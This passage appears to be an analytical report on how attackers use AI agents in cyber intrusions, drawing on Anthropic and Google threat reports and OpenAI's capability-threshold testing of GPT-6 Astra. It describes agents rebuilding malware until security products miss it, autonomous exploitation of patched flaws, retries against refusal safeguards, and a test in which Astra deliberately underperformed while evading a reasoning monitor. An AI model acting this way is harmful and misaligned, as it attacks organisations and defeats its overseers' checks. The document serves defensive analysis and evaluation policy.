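Studying only banned accounts can hide a link between skill and risk. Suppose 60 percent of skilled attackers and 30 percent of unskilled ones are high-risk. Suppose also that the company catches 10 percent of the skilled high-risk attackers, who hide well, and 30 percent of all other attackers. Among those caught, 33 percent of the skilled and 30 percent of the unskilled would be high-risk, so a real difference of 30 percentage points would shrink to 3. The bias could also exaggerate the link if investigators collect more detail about skilled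 attackers whom they already consider dangerous.

Anthropic's reports show that people with modest skills were using Claude for hands-on work inside networks, but the reports can't establish whether orchestration matters more than skill among attackers in general.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and new products and models may explain more of it. Klein told CyberScoop in November 2025 that attackers had been copying text out of chatbot conversations in March 2025 and had turned to Claude Code after its release to write scripts faster.

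The analysis reports no fine-tuning and does not count retries.

### The Russian group's automated loop

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable rather than typical. The hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

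The most relevant case is GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

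This is a retry-and-search loop in which the security product serves as the verifier. Intruders often can't tell whether a defender has noticed them. The loop gave this group some indication, but malware that passes one product may still alert another product or a person who sees unusual activity on the network.

Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy. Claude ran commands and stole passwords and data, while a person made each targeting decision. Some scheduled jobs, including the collection of files from victims' cloud storage, ran with no human involvement. People intervened mainly to revise the stored instructions that guided the agents. The case therefore documents automated retrying and human changes to the scaffold. It is reasonable to infer that the agents also learned in context from each detection, but Anthropic doesn't describe what the agents did with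 that information.

Anthropic argues that such loops shift the burden back onto defenders, who used to slow attackers down by publishing new ways to detect their tools. In a simple model of this effect, if a version of the malware lasts L days before detection and the group needs R days to replace it, the group has working malware for a fraction L / (L + R) of the time.

| Time until detection | Working malware if a rebuild takes 10 days | If a rebuild takes 1 day |
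|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50% of the time | 91% of the time |
| 2 days | 17% of the time | 67% of the time |

With these assumed numbers, faster detection does much less harm to a group that can rebuild quickly. The model assumes that every rebuild works and leaves out the other benefits of detection, such as finding machines the group has already infected. In its written account, Anthropic gives no success rate, number of rounds or running time for the loop, and says only that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

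This case has better outside evidence than GTG-1002. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the September report includes technical indicators that security teams can use. Microsoft had also investigated the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi and linked them to part of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's findings support Anthropic's account of who the attackers were and how they reached some victims, but not its account of the rebuilding loop.

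### Other groups in the September report

Several other groups had automated more of their work than GTG-20006. The table covers four of the hacking cases.

| Group | What the agents did | What people did | Adaptation that Anthropic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Rebuilt detected malware and carried out parts of intrusions | Chose targets and revised stored instructions | Automated retries, scaffold changes |
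| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | Looked for unknown flaws and tested attacks on lab copies | Built the workflows and took part in intrusions | Automated retries, saved memory |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Explored unfamiliar systems and extracted data | Set general goals and ran the extortion | In-context learning |
| GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | Scouted targets and reviewed code and findings | Chose targets and published stolen data | A scaffold with sub-agents |

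GTG-10007 provides the clearest real example of retrying on resettable targets. Its agents guessed at possible flaws in security products and network equipment, then tested and revised their attacks on the group's own copies, where failure carried little risk. Anthropic reports that one workflow yielded more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in one major security product, but it isn't clear how many of the workflow's findings were real. The agents also drew on knowledge the group had built up, so each new search could start from earlier results.

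CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributes this research to two undergraduates, but Anthropic describes a larger group that included two students, one of whom had interned at a security company. The case is therefore weak evidence about what complete novices can do.

The ShinyHunters cases provide better evidence of learning within a run. Operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered, so they gave the model a goal and let it examine the environment, write scripts and keep going until it finished. In one intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. Anthropic gives no comparable time for people working without AI, so the size of the gain is unknown.

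Another group, GTG-50020, broke into one AI vendor and then used a similar approach, adjusted slightly for each target, to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which it never got. The campaign shows that an attacker can try a method that worked once on new targets with little extra effort, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the thirty attacks succeeded.

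Scaffolds also spread between groups. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020 and the hacktivist both used publicly available attack frameworks, which gave them much of what GTG-1002 had built for itself. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 organisations, a higher rate than GTG-1002's. This is weak evidence about which scaffold was better, because the hacktivist's targets included political parties and media outlets, while GTG-1002 targeted major technology companies and governments.

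Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. In its view, autonomy mainly lowers the cost of each attack, which makes more organisations worth attacking.

### Fine-tuning outside the company's view

Anthropic does not describe an attacker fine-tuning a model in any of its hacking cases. In the September report, however, it accuses seven AI laboratories based in China of illicit distillation, or secretly collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models.

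One of these accusations concerns hacking. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, turned public records of software flaws into capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges shortly before it released GLM-5.3. It then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Zhipu had first tried to use Fable, but gave up because of its stronger safeguards.

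This is training before release rather than adaptation, though it could still help attackers who download the model. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, has not published evidence of how much the solutions improved GLM-5.3.

An attacker who wanted to fine-tune a model would most likely download an open-weight one and train it on private or rented machines. None of that work has to pass through Anthropic's systems, so the company could learn of it only if the attacker also used Claude for part of the job, such as writing the training code. SenseTime, another of the accused laboratories, did use Claude in this way, to build its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

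Anthropic's failure to find any fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't do it. If 5 percent of the 832 banned attackers (about 42) had also fine-tuned a model elsewhere, and each had a 1 in 50 chance of leaving a trace of it in their use of Claude, there would be a 43 percent chance that Anthropic saw no sign of it. The sample may also contain unusually few such attackers, since someone with a well-trained private model has less reason to use Claude.

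*Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), by the security vendor ThreatDown, notes that people have already used Hugging Face to download models with their guardrails removed. The downloads don't show that criminals used the models, however, and removing a model's refusals doesn't make it better at attacking.

Providers can miss other parts of an operation too. ThreatDown describes an attacker who used both Claude and OpenAI's models to break into Mexican government organisations, so neither company's records would contain the whole attack. In a surveillance case from Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that then ran on local models. Anthropic banned the account and stopped the design work but could not affect the system already in use.

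Even when attackers use Claude, Anthropic may not know who they are. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for queries to Fable so that it can detect misuse. Retention helps investigators connect requests that look harmless individually, but it provides no information about models that run elsewhere.

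Outsiders also depend on what the company decides to publish. Martin notes that the September report gives no overall figures for misuse, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how common these cases are. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless others reward or require it. Even full disclosure by every provider would leave a large gap in the evidence on fine-tuning, and better evidence would probably have to come from investigators who recover an attacker's own machines.

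## Google's reports on automated intrusions in 2026

Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from its own customers' accounts, but Google can also study attacks from the victim's side because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the May edition of a regular report, draws on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. Google can therefore describe attacks that used other companies' models, or models on the attackers' own machines. Later in 2026, Google published two cases in which agents did most of the work. The September case was a mass theft of credentials, and the November case involved a system called exploit_agent.

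### Credentials stolen in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to attack others. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions for agents. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems and collected thousands of third-party credentials.

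The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the agents carried out the original break-in within that time, while SiliconANGLE describes the break-in as the attacker's own first step.

The prepared instructions and the division of work among agents formed a scaffold that the attacker could reuse. The agents used in-context learning to handle errors as they arose, without an operator. They also carried out a search, trying many systems and keeping any credentials they found. They changed network addresses automatically, which makes it harder for defenders to stop repeated attempts by blocking an address.

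CyberInsider reports that Google found no new hacking technique in the campaign and considered its speed and independence the important features. Speed alone is weak evidence of adaptation. Two thousand credentials in six hours would be more than five a minute. Ordinary scanning software can also work that fast, but it can't repair itself when a scan breaks. Suppose ten errors interrupt a campaign, and a person takes 20 minutes to notice and fix each one, while an agent takes two. The errors would delay the campaign by three hours and 20 minutes if a person fixed them, but by only 20 minutes if an agent did. Neither SiliconANGLE nor ITPro reports how many errors the agents met or fixed, so the actual time saved is unknown.

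Google didn't consider this a fully autonomous attack, and in September it said it had not yet seen one. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) describes the agents of that period as coordinating parts of an attack under human direction.

Google also found an exposed server running a separate platform called Recon, which included stored instructions and a memory component. According to CyberInsider, Recon could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets. The validation could serve as a verifier, but the discovery doesn't show how much the validation or the memory improved the attacks.

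### What exploit_agent did without a person

A security patch gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was. Exploit_agent followed patches to popular web software, identified the flaws they fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on them. Google found it on an exposed server. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google named no group or state and described the hackers as Russian-speaking because of Russian comments in the code. Victims' data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

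Otto writes that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack with no person involved at any stage. However, the sentence he quotes from the report describes attackers using such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which doesn't necessarily include what they did after breaking in. The server also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access, but Otto doesn't say whether agents or people ran them.

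Mancini (2026), in *Google*, weakens the claim further, reporting that Google's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5", where AI models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Somebody also had to set up exploit_agent and supply its access keys. Most plausibly, nobody approved individual attacks once the system was running. In the GTG-1002 campaign that Anthropic reported, by contrast, people approved the step from scouting to attack. OpenAI's test agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July without human direction, so exploit_agent can be a first only among deliberate attackers.

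The system relied mainly on its scaffold and on search. Several agents and models shared the work, and each patch gave them another flaw to try against many websites. There is less evidence of in-context learning here than in the credential theft. A model had to reason about each patch, but the accounts don't show whether it learned from failed exploits.

| | Six-hour credential theft | exploit_agent |
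|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Prepared instructions and several agents | Several agents and models |
| In-context learning | Agents fixed errors during the campaign | Models analysed patches, but no account describes recovery from failed exploits |
| Search | Scans of many systems | Attacks based on successive patches |
| Fine-tuning | No account mentions any | No account mentions any |
| Known result | Thousands of credentials | Stolen data, but no published number of victims |

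### How well the attacks worked

Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The stolen data shows that the operator got into some systems, but the operator may have done so with the password-guessing scripts on the same server rather than the AI-written exploits.

The evidence on AI-written exploits in general is mixed. On 21 October, vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Otto reports that hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, most of which didn't work and were probably AI-generated. He doesn't link them to exploit_agent, so they are weak evidence about its success rate.

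A low success rate may not protect many victims if attackers can find and copy the exploits that work. If 300 exploits appear and each independently has a 2 percent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent. The probability could be much lower if the models that wrote the exploits misunderstood the flaw in the same way. Google's May report describes attackers experimenting with agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make exploits more reliable before using them. Exploits prepared this way could work more often than those that appeared in October.

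Attacks on PaperCut's print-management servers provide better evidence of results. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that attackers were already exploiting two flaws in these servers in late August. Researchers then used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. Its operators probably used language models to build their exploits, but Riley doesn't say that agents ran the campaign. The campaign is therefore good evidence that searching across many targets is valuable, but weaker evidence of autonomy.

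Google says automated tools currently leave noisy traces, which make them easier to detect. This helps only if defenders can respond in time. In one of the PaperCut intrusions, the attackers went from their first foothold to administrator control of the victim's domain within minutes. A defender who read an alert an hour later could use it in the clean-up but could not prevent the takeover. Traces from early victims can still protect later victims if defenders share them quickly.

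### Known flaws and the race to patch

John Hultquist, the threat group's chief analyst, told reporters that most attackers aren't using groundbreaking methods. Matthews quotes him as saying they still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Google also thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws than to look for unknown ones. A patch gives the model limited material to study, whereas an unknown flaw could be anywhere in the software.

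If Google is right, much of the danger comes from how many organisations an attacker can reach before they install a patch. A simple model shows how speed affects this. Suppose half of the organisations that are still vulnerable install the patch every h days. After t days, the share still vulnerable is

2^(−t/h)

The table gives this share for two assumed patching speeds.

| Time until the attacker has a working exploit | Still vulnerable if half patch every 10 days | If half patch every 2 days |
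|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 93% | 71% |
| 4 days | 76% | 25% |
| 14 days | 38% | 0.8% |

Faster patching cuts the vulnerable share from 38 percent to less than 1 percent when an attacker needs two weeks to write an exploit, but only from 93 to 71 percent when the attacker needs a day. Faster exploit writing therefore removes much of the protection that prompt patching used to give.

Search also makes up for unreliable exploits. If 5,000 organisations run the software, half of those still vulnerable patch every 10 days, and the exploit works on 5 percent of the unpatched ones, an attacker who tries them all after one day gets into about 230. Waiting two weeks reduces that to about 95. Failure at any one organisation matters little to this attacker, as with the profit-seeking attacker that Zhuo and colleagues describe.

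The model leaves out the time needed to find and attack targets. It also assumes that every organisation eventually patches, but some never do and remain vulnerable even to slow attackers. And it describes attackers who will accept any victim. A spy who wants the files of one well-patched company gains little from vulnerable organisations elsewhere, and would depend more on an agent's ability to learn inside that company's network.

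### Why zero-day counts don't measure AI's share

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its vendor knows about it or can fix it. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

The August jump is probably more than random variation. If zero-days occurred independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2 percent of months would have 22 or more. But zero-days aren't always independent. Attackers used the two PaperCut flaws together, so one operation may have added two to the August total.

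Even a real increase could have several causes. More attackers, better detection or a few unusually productive groups could each raise the total, which includes attackers who didn't use AI as well as those who did. A single high month is also too little to establish a trend.

Google can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI to find a given flaw. In May, it reported the first zero-day exploit it believed had been developed with AI, which criminals had planned to use in a mass attack. Google recognised the model's involvement partly from the style of the code, which included tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score. It might not have recognised AI involvement in a more carefully edited exploit. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) quotes Hultquist as saying that for every zero-day traced to AI, "there are probably many more out there". His guess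 is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a number to subtract from the monthly total.

The zero-day count also excludes attacks on flaws that already have a patch, which are the attacks exploit_agent was designed to carry out. exploit_agent could have broken into thousands of unpatched websites without adding to Google's figures. If attackers switched from unknown flaws to patched ones, the zero-day count could fall while the number of victims rose.

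### Local models and the question of fine-tuning

Exploit_agent used both frontier models and locally hosted ones. Riley, Otto and Matthews don't mention fine-tuning either kind of model, and neither do the press accounts of the credential theft. They also don't identify the local models or say which parts of the work those models did. The local models could have been ordinary downloads or models that somebody had trained for hacking.

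The absence of any mention of training is slightly stronger evidence here than the lack of fine-tuning in Anthropic's cases, because Google examined an attacker's own server, which might have held training records or altered weights. But a server that coordinates attacks need not hold the models it calls, so training could have happened elsewhere.

Google's May report describes attackers experimenting with a public collection based on more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which a model could consult while analysing code. The collection offers attackers some of what they might want from fine-tuning, because it gives a model specialist knowledge without changing its weights, but Google doesn't report how much it improved the results. Google describes the effect as in-context learning, although the collection is part of the scaffold.

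Attackers may also run models themselves to avoid monitoring. SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected China-linked group, UNC6508, appears to have put open-weight models inside victims' cloud systems, where companies that monitor commercial models could not see its prompts. A provider could still have cut off exploit_agent's access to frontier models if it had recognised the activity. Matthews reports that criminals make this harder by selling stolen access to paid AI services.

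Computing costs might not stop such attackers from training a model. Matthews writes that criminals took over companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems, leaving some victims with more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. Normann and colleagues spent only about $121 training their small model. An attacker with stolen computing would still need suitable practice tasks and the skill to train a model on them, and Google's cases include no evidence that anyone had both.

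### Public scaffolds in live attacks

The operators of exploit_agent had their own system, but other attackers now start from ready-made frameworks. Google's May report describes a suspected China-linked attacker using two of these, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. By 30 October, Google and Mandiant considered the problem serious enough to issue separate guidance for defenders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers intrusions that used ARTEX and similar frameworks.

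The November report added two more cases. Riley writes that one attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and that another used a customised platform based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia between late August and early October. These cases show that attackers with different targets are using public frameworks, but not how common such attackers are. Some of the apparent spread may come from investigators having learned what to look for. In the intrusions Riley describes, the frameworks automated separate steps rather than whole attacks.

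SiliconANGLE reports that an alleged China-linked espionage group tried to design its own framework with Gemini's help, but Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved before the group succeeded. Google can interrupt this kind of development on its own service, but it cannot recall a public framework that attackers have already copied and can connect to another model.

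## How capability thresholds count adaptation

Attackers can connect a public framework to any model they can access, so a developer has to judge before release what its model could do in other people's hands. The largest developers do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Whether a model reaches a threshold in testing depends on the testers' effort, because a model that falls short in one brief run may reach it with ten long runs and better tools.

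The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cybersecurity levels. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws also counts. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

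- Given tools, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it needs them during development as well. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

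The High and Critical levels are closer than their names suggest. In December 2025, OpenAI explained High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. Critical differs mainly in covering more systems and requiring the model to work without human help. An agent working alone has to recover from its own failures, so Critical implicitly requires in-context learning. Its definition also allows for a scaffold, since it refers to a "tool-augmented" model, but it sets no limit on time, money or attempts.

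OpenAI was already watching one form of adaptation, its models' longer autonomous runs. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company linked the models' growing hacking ability to these runs, which it thought could make brute-force attacks possible.

### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra allowed

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra might meet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and its summary of the finding matches the condition on unknown flaws. OpenAI released the model two days later and described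 the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Attempts | Budget | Tools and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known browser flaws | Five per flaw, with progress pooled | No stated token limit | Source code, the patch, a description of the flaw, debugging tools |
| Newer browser test, 20 recent flaws | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but OpenAI adapted the test from ExploitBench |
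| Supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | Not stated | 29 hours plus 12 for the browser, under 12 for the operating system | Codex, web access, up to 64 sub-agents, source code, debuggers |
| Irregular's three test suites | Not stated | Not stated | Isolated environments without public internet |

ExploitBench gives the most credit for retrying. It tests agents on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and allows five attempts at each flaw. If an agent reaches one stage of an attack on its first attempt and a different stage on its third, it gets credit for both. If any attempt achieves full code execution, the agent earns full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

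An unreliable agent can get a perfect score under this rule. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt on every flaw would succeed at least once in five attempts on 97 percent of flaws, and would have a 27 percent chance of a perfect score on all 41. An attacker with a private copy of the browser could make many more than five attempts.

Memory is a bigger concern. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built the newer test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also produced far fewer tokens than Sol, so longer output cannot explain its higher success rate, which probably came mostly from training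 before release. The published results are for Daybreak Blue, an access level for approved defenders, not the version ordinary customers get.

OpenAI's supervised attacks allowed the most adaptation within a run. Experts watched for safety and checked results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The experts acted as a verifier, though an attacker could have learned the same thing by trying the exploit on the public release.

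Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents, so those 41 hours could have included up to 2,624 hours of agent work, or about 109 days for one agent. The result therefore reflects parallel search and a division of labour as well as learning within a run. OpenAI ran its standard Codex scaffold and published no comparison with a single agent, so it is unknown how much the sub-agents contributed.

The hacking tests in the system card don't include the further training that an attacker with the weights could attempt. OpenAI states that fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal more ability than its tests did.

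### Irregular's outside assessment

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gave the models security goals on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate rose most on the easy challenges, from 14 to 63 percent, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest.

Astra averaged 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, more than twice Sol's 27 percent. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and Sol solved six. If Irregular ran every scenario equally often, Astra succeeded 66 percent of the time on the scenarios it could solve, compared with 45 percent for Sol. If Sol had solved three more scenarios at its 45 percent rate, its average would have risen only to about 41 percent, so more than half of the improvement came from greater reliability, which could mean better recovery or fewer mistakes.

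Success on short tasks that test evasion barely changed, from 51 percent for Sol to 52 percent for Astra. Astra is much better than Sol at breaking in, but if these tasks reflect stealth on real networks, it is no harder to detect. Detection matters because retrying helps less the more often a failure gets the attacker shut out.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's staff saw two on targets they call hardened. The companies may define "hardened" differently, or the testing conditions may explain the gap, since OpenAI's agents had web access and Irregular's did not. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because Irregular doesn't report its number of runs, its token limits or whether it used sub-agents.

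OpenAI's supervised tests also cover only two types of target, while the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems. The framework allows this kind of judgement because OpenAI weighs all the evidence instead of applying a fixed score. AISI's later Zero Energy result adds support for the condition on complete attacks.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

Limited testing can show that a model has passed a threshold, but not that it has stayed below one. More runs or better tools could only have strengthened the finding that Astra was Critical, but they might have changed the category of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

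Such tests can miss the kind of adaptation seen in the July intrusion, when about 700 agents exchanged notes while attacking Hugging Face. The largest group in the hacking tests on Astra's card had 64 sub-agents. The intrusion doesn't prove that OpenAI rated Sol too low, because most of the agents ran on a model other than Sol, and nobody has shown that Hugging Face's systems met the framework's standard for hardening.

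A model could also hide its ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms by choice, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

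### The safeguards that followed

In August, before it was sure of Astra's rating, OpenAI restricted the network and tool access of the model's test environments, strengthened the encryption of its weights and extended monitoring to its every agentic use, including training. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. At that stage, OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet the new controls.

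Other delays resulted from the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back a large reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August, while it set stricter requirements for the training environment.

The safeguards at release limit adaptation as well as single harmful answers. OpenAI blocks users outside its trusted-access programme from running large-scale agentic searches for flaws and from developing chained exploits. Its threat model includes people who repeat attempts, or who split an attack into steps that each look acceptable, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. Users who keep trying to chain exploits can face tighter account limits or a ban.

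How often Astra completes exploit requests depends heavily on the user's access level. In one of OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4 percent of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit under its ordinary safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. The ability that earned the Critical rating is therefore mostly unavailable to ordinary customers, unless they bypass the safeguards or take over a trusted account.

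Attackers can also retry against safeguards. In a test using prompts designed to defeat cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If ten such prompts each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working against Astra, the chance that at least one would work is 59 percent. This calculation is simplified, because prompts aimed at the same weakness are not independent and a real attacker would also face monitors and account bans. In a related test, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts, which is the right measure against attackers who can retry.

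### What the other rules require of testers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The absence is notable because OpenAI and Google both have a cyber threshold, and because *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, was the first report in its series to deal with a single area of risk. Anthropic does still restrict hacking, as Claude Fable 5's refusal of every Cybench attempt shows.

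Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more specific about adaptation. The 2023 version had testers use 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's abilities, and called for a sixfold buffer below each threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with a requirement to match the effort expected of real adversaries. It also required new testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made after the model's main training. The second trigger counted adaptation directly, because a better scaffold or further fine-tuning could make a new test necessary even if nobody had trained a larger model. The current policy contains none of these rules. Anthropic had found that specific methods go out of date as research advances.

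It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, though the policy doesn't require that analysis to cover hacking.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has a cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it before a model crosses the actual threshold between assessments. In testing, it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", and aims to cover the systems that people are likely to build with the model. Google itself decides what is appropriate, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*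 criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names more of the mechanisms. It has a safety chapter for providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to test models with state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of potential attackers and the model's expected use. The appendix lists computation at test time, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning as examples, so a signatory could argue that a particular test didn't need all of them.

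| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scaffolds | Best available | No set standard | "Appropriate" ones | Listed as an example |
| Large budgets | Highest-capability settings, no amount | No set standard | "Appropriate" computation | Listed as an example, no amount |
| Repeated runs | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named, but part of computation at test time |
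| Fine-tuning | If OpenAI will release the weights | No set standard | Not named | Listed as an example |
| New assessment after release | Major updates, new features, offering fine-tuning, releasing weights, or better testing methods | Every three to six months, and for significantly more capable models | New versions with a material rise in ability | Trigger points that the provider chooses, plus monitoring |

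None of these texts sets a budget or a number of runs, so two evaluators could follow the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. If the threshold were 20 percent, the model in AISI's example would fall below it with 2 million tokens (5 percent) and exceed it with 50 million (30 percent).

The rules on retesting leave another gap. An outsider may publish a scaffold that makes a six-month-old model much more dangerous without any change by the developer. Google's reassessment rule is triggered by a new version of its own model, though its monitoring after release might still detect the change. OpenAI promises to watch for better ways to elicit a model's capabilities and to reassess its tests "as needed", but sets no deadline. Anthropic's regular reports have a deadline but no cyber threshold.

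Under the EU code, providers run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, test-time computation or affordances (what a model can reach and use). A provider could commit to retesting whenever customers get a larger token budget or a new tool, but it could also choose less demanding triggers. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can determine whether it counts as a systemic risk.

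### Testing until the gains level off

One proposed remedy is to keep adding runs, tokens and better scaffolds until the score stops rising. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out, as all ten were in McFadyen and colleagues' CTF data, is only a lower bound on capability. If the score levels off, a richer attacker would gain little by spending more, and the rating would not depend on a limit somebody chose for convenience.

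Cost is the most obvious objection. The number of failed runs needed to be 95 percent confident that an agent succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 a run, so that comes to about $500,000 for a single network. Rates this low can still matter to a criminal with thousands of targets, but no evaluator could afford to rule them out on every kind of target.

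There may also be no natural point at which to stop raising the token budget, because AISI found that each doubling brought a steady gain. If a doubling adds three points, a tenfold increase adds about ten. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as levelled off when a tenfold increase added less than one point. Under steady growth, the score wouldn't meet that standard until the model had solved nearly all the tasks.

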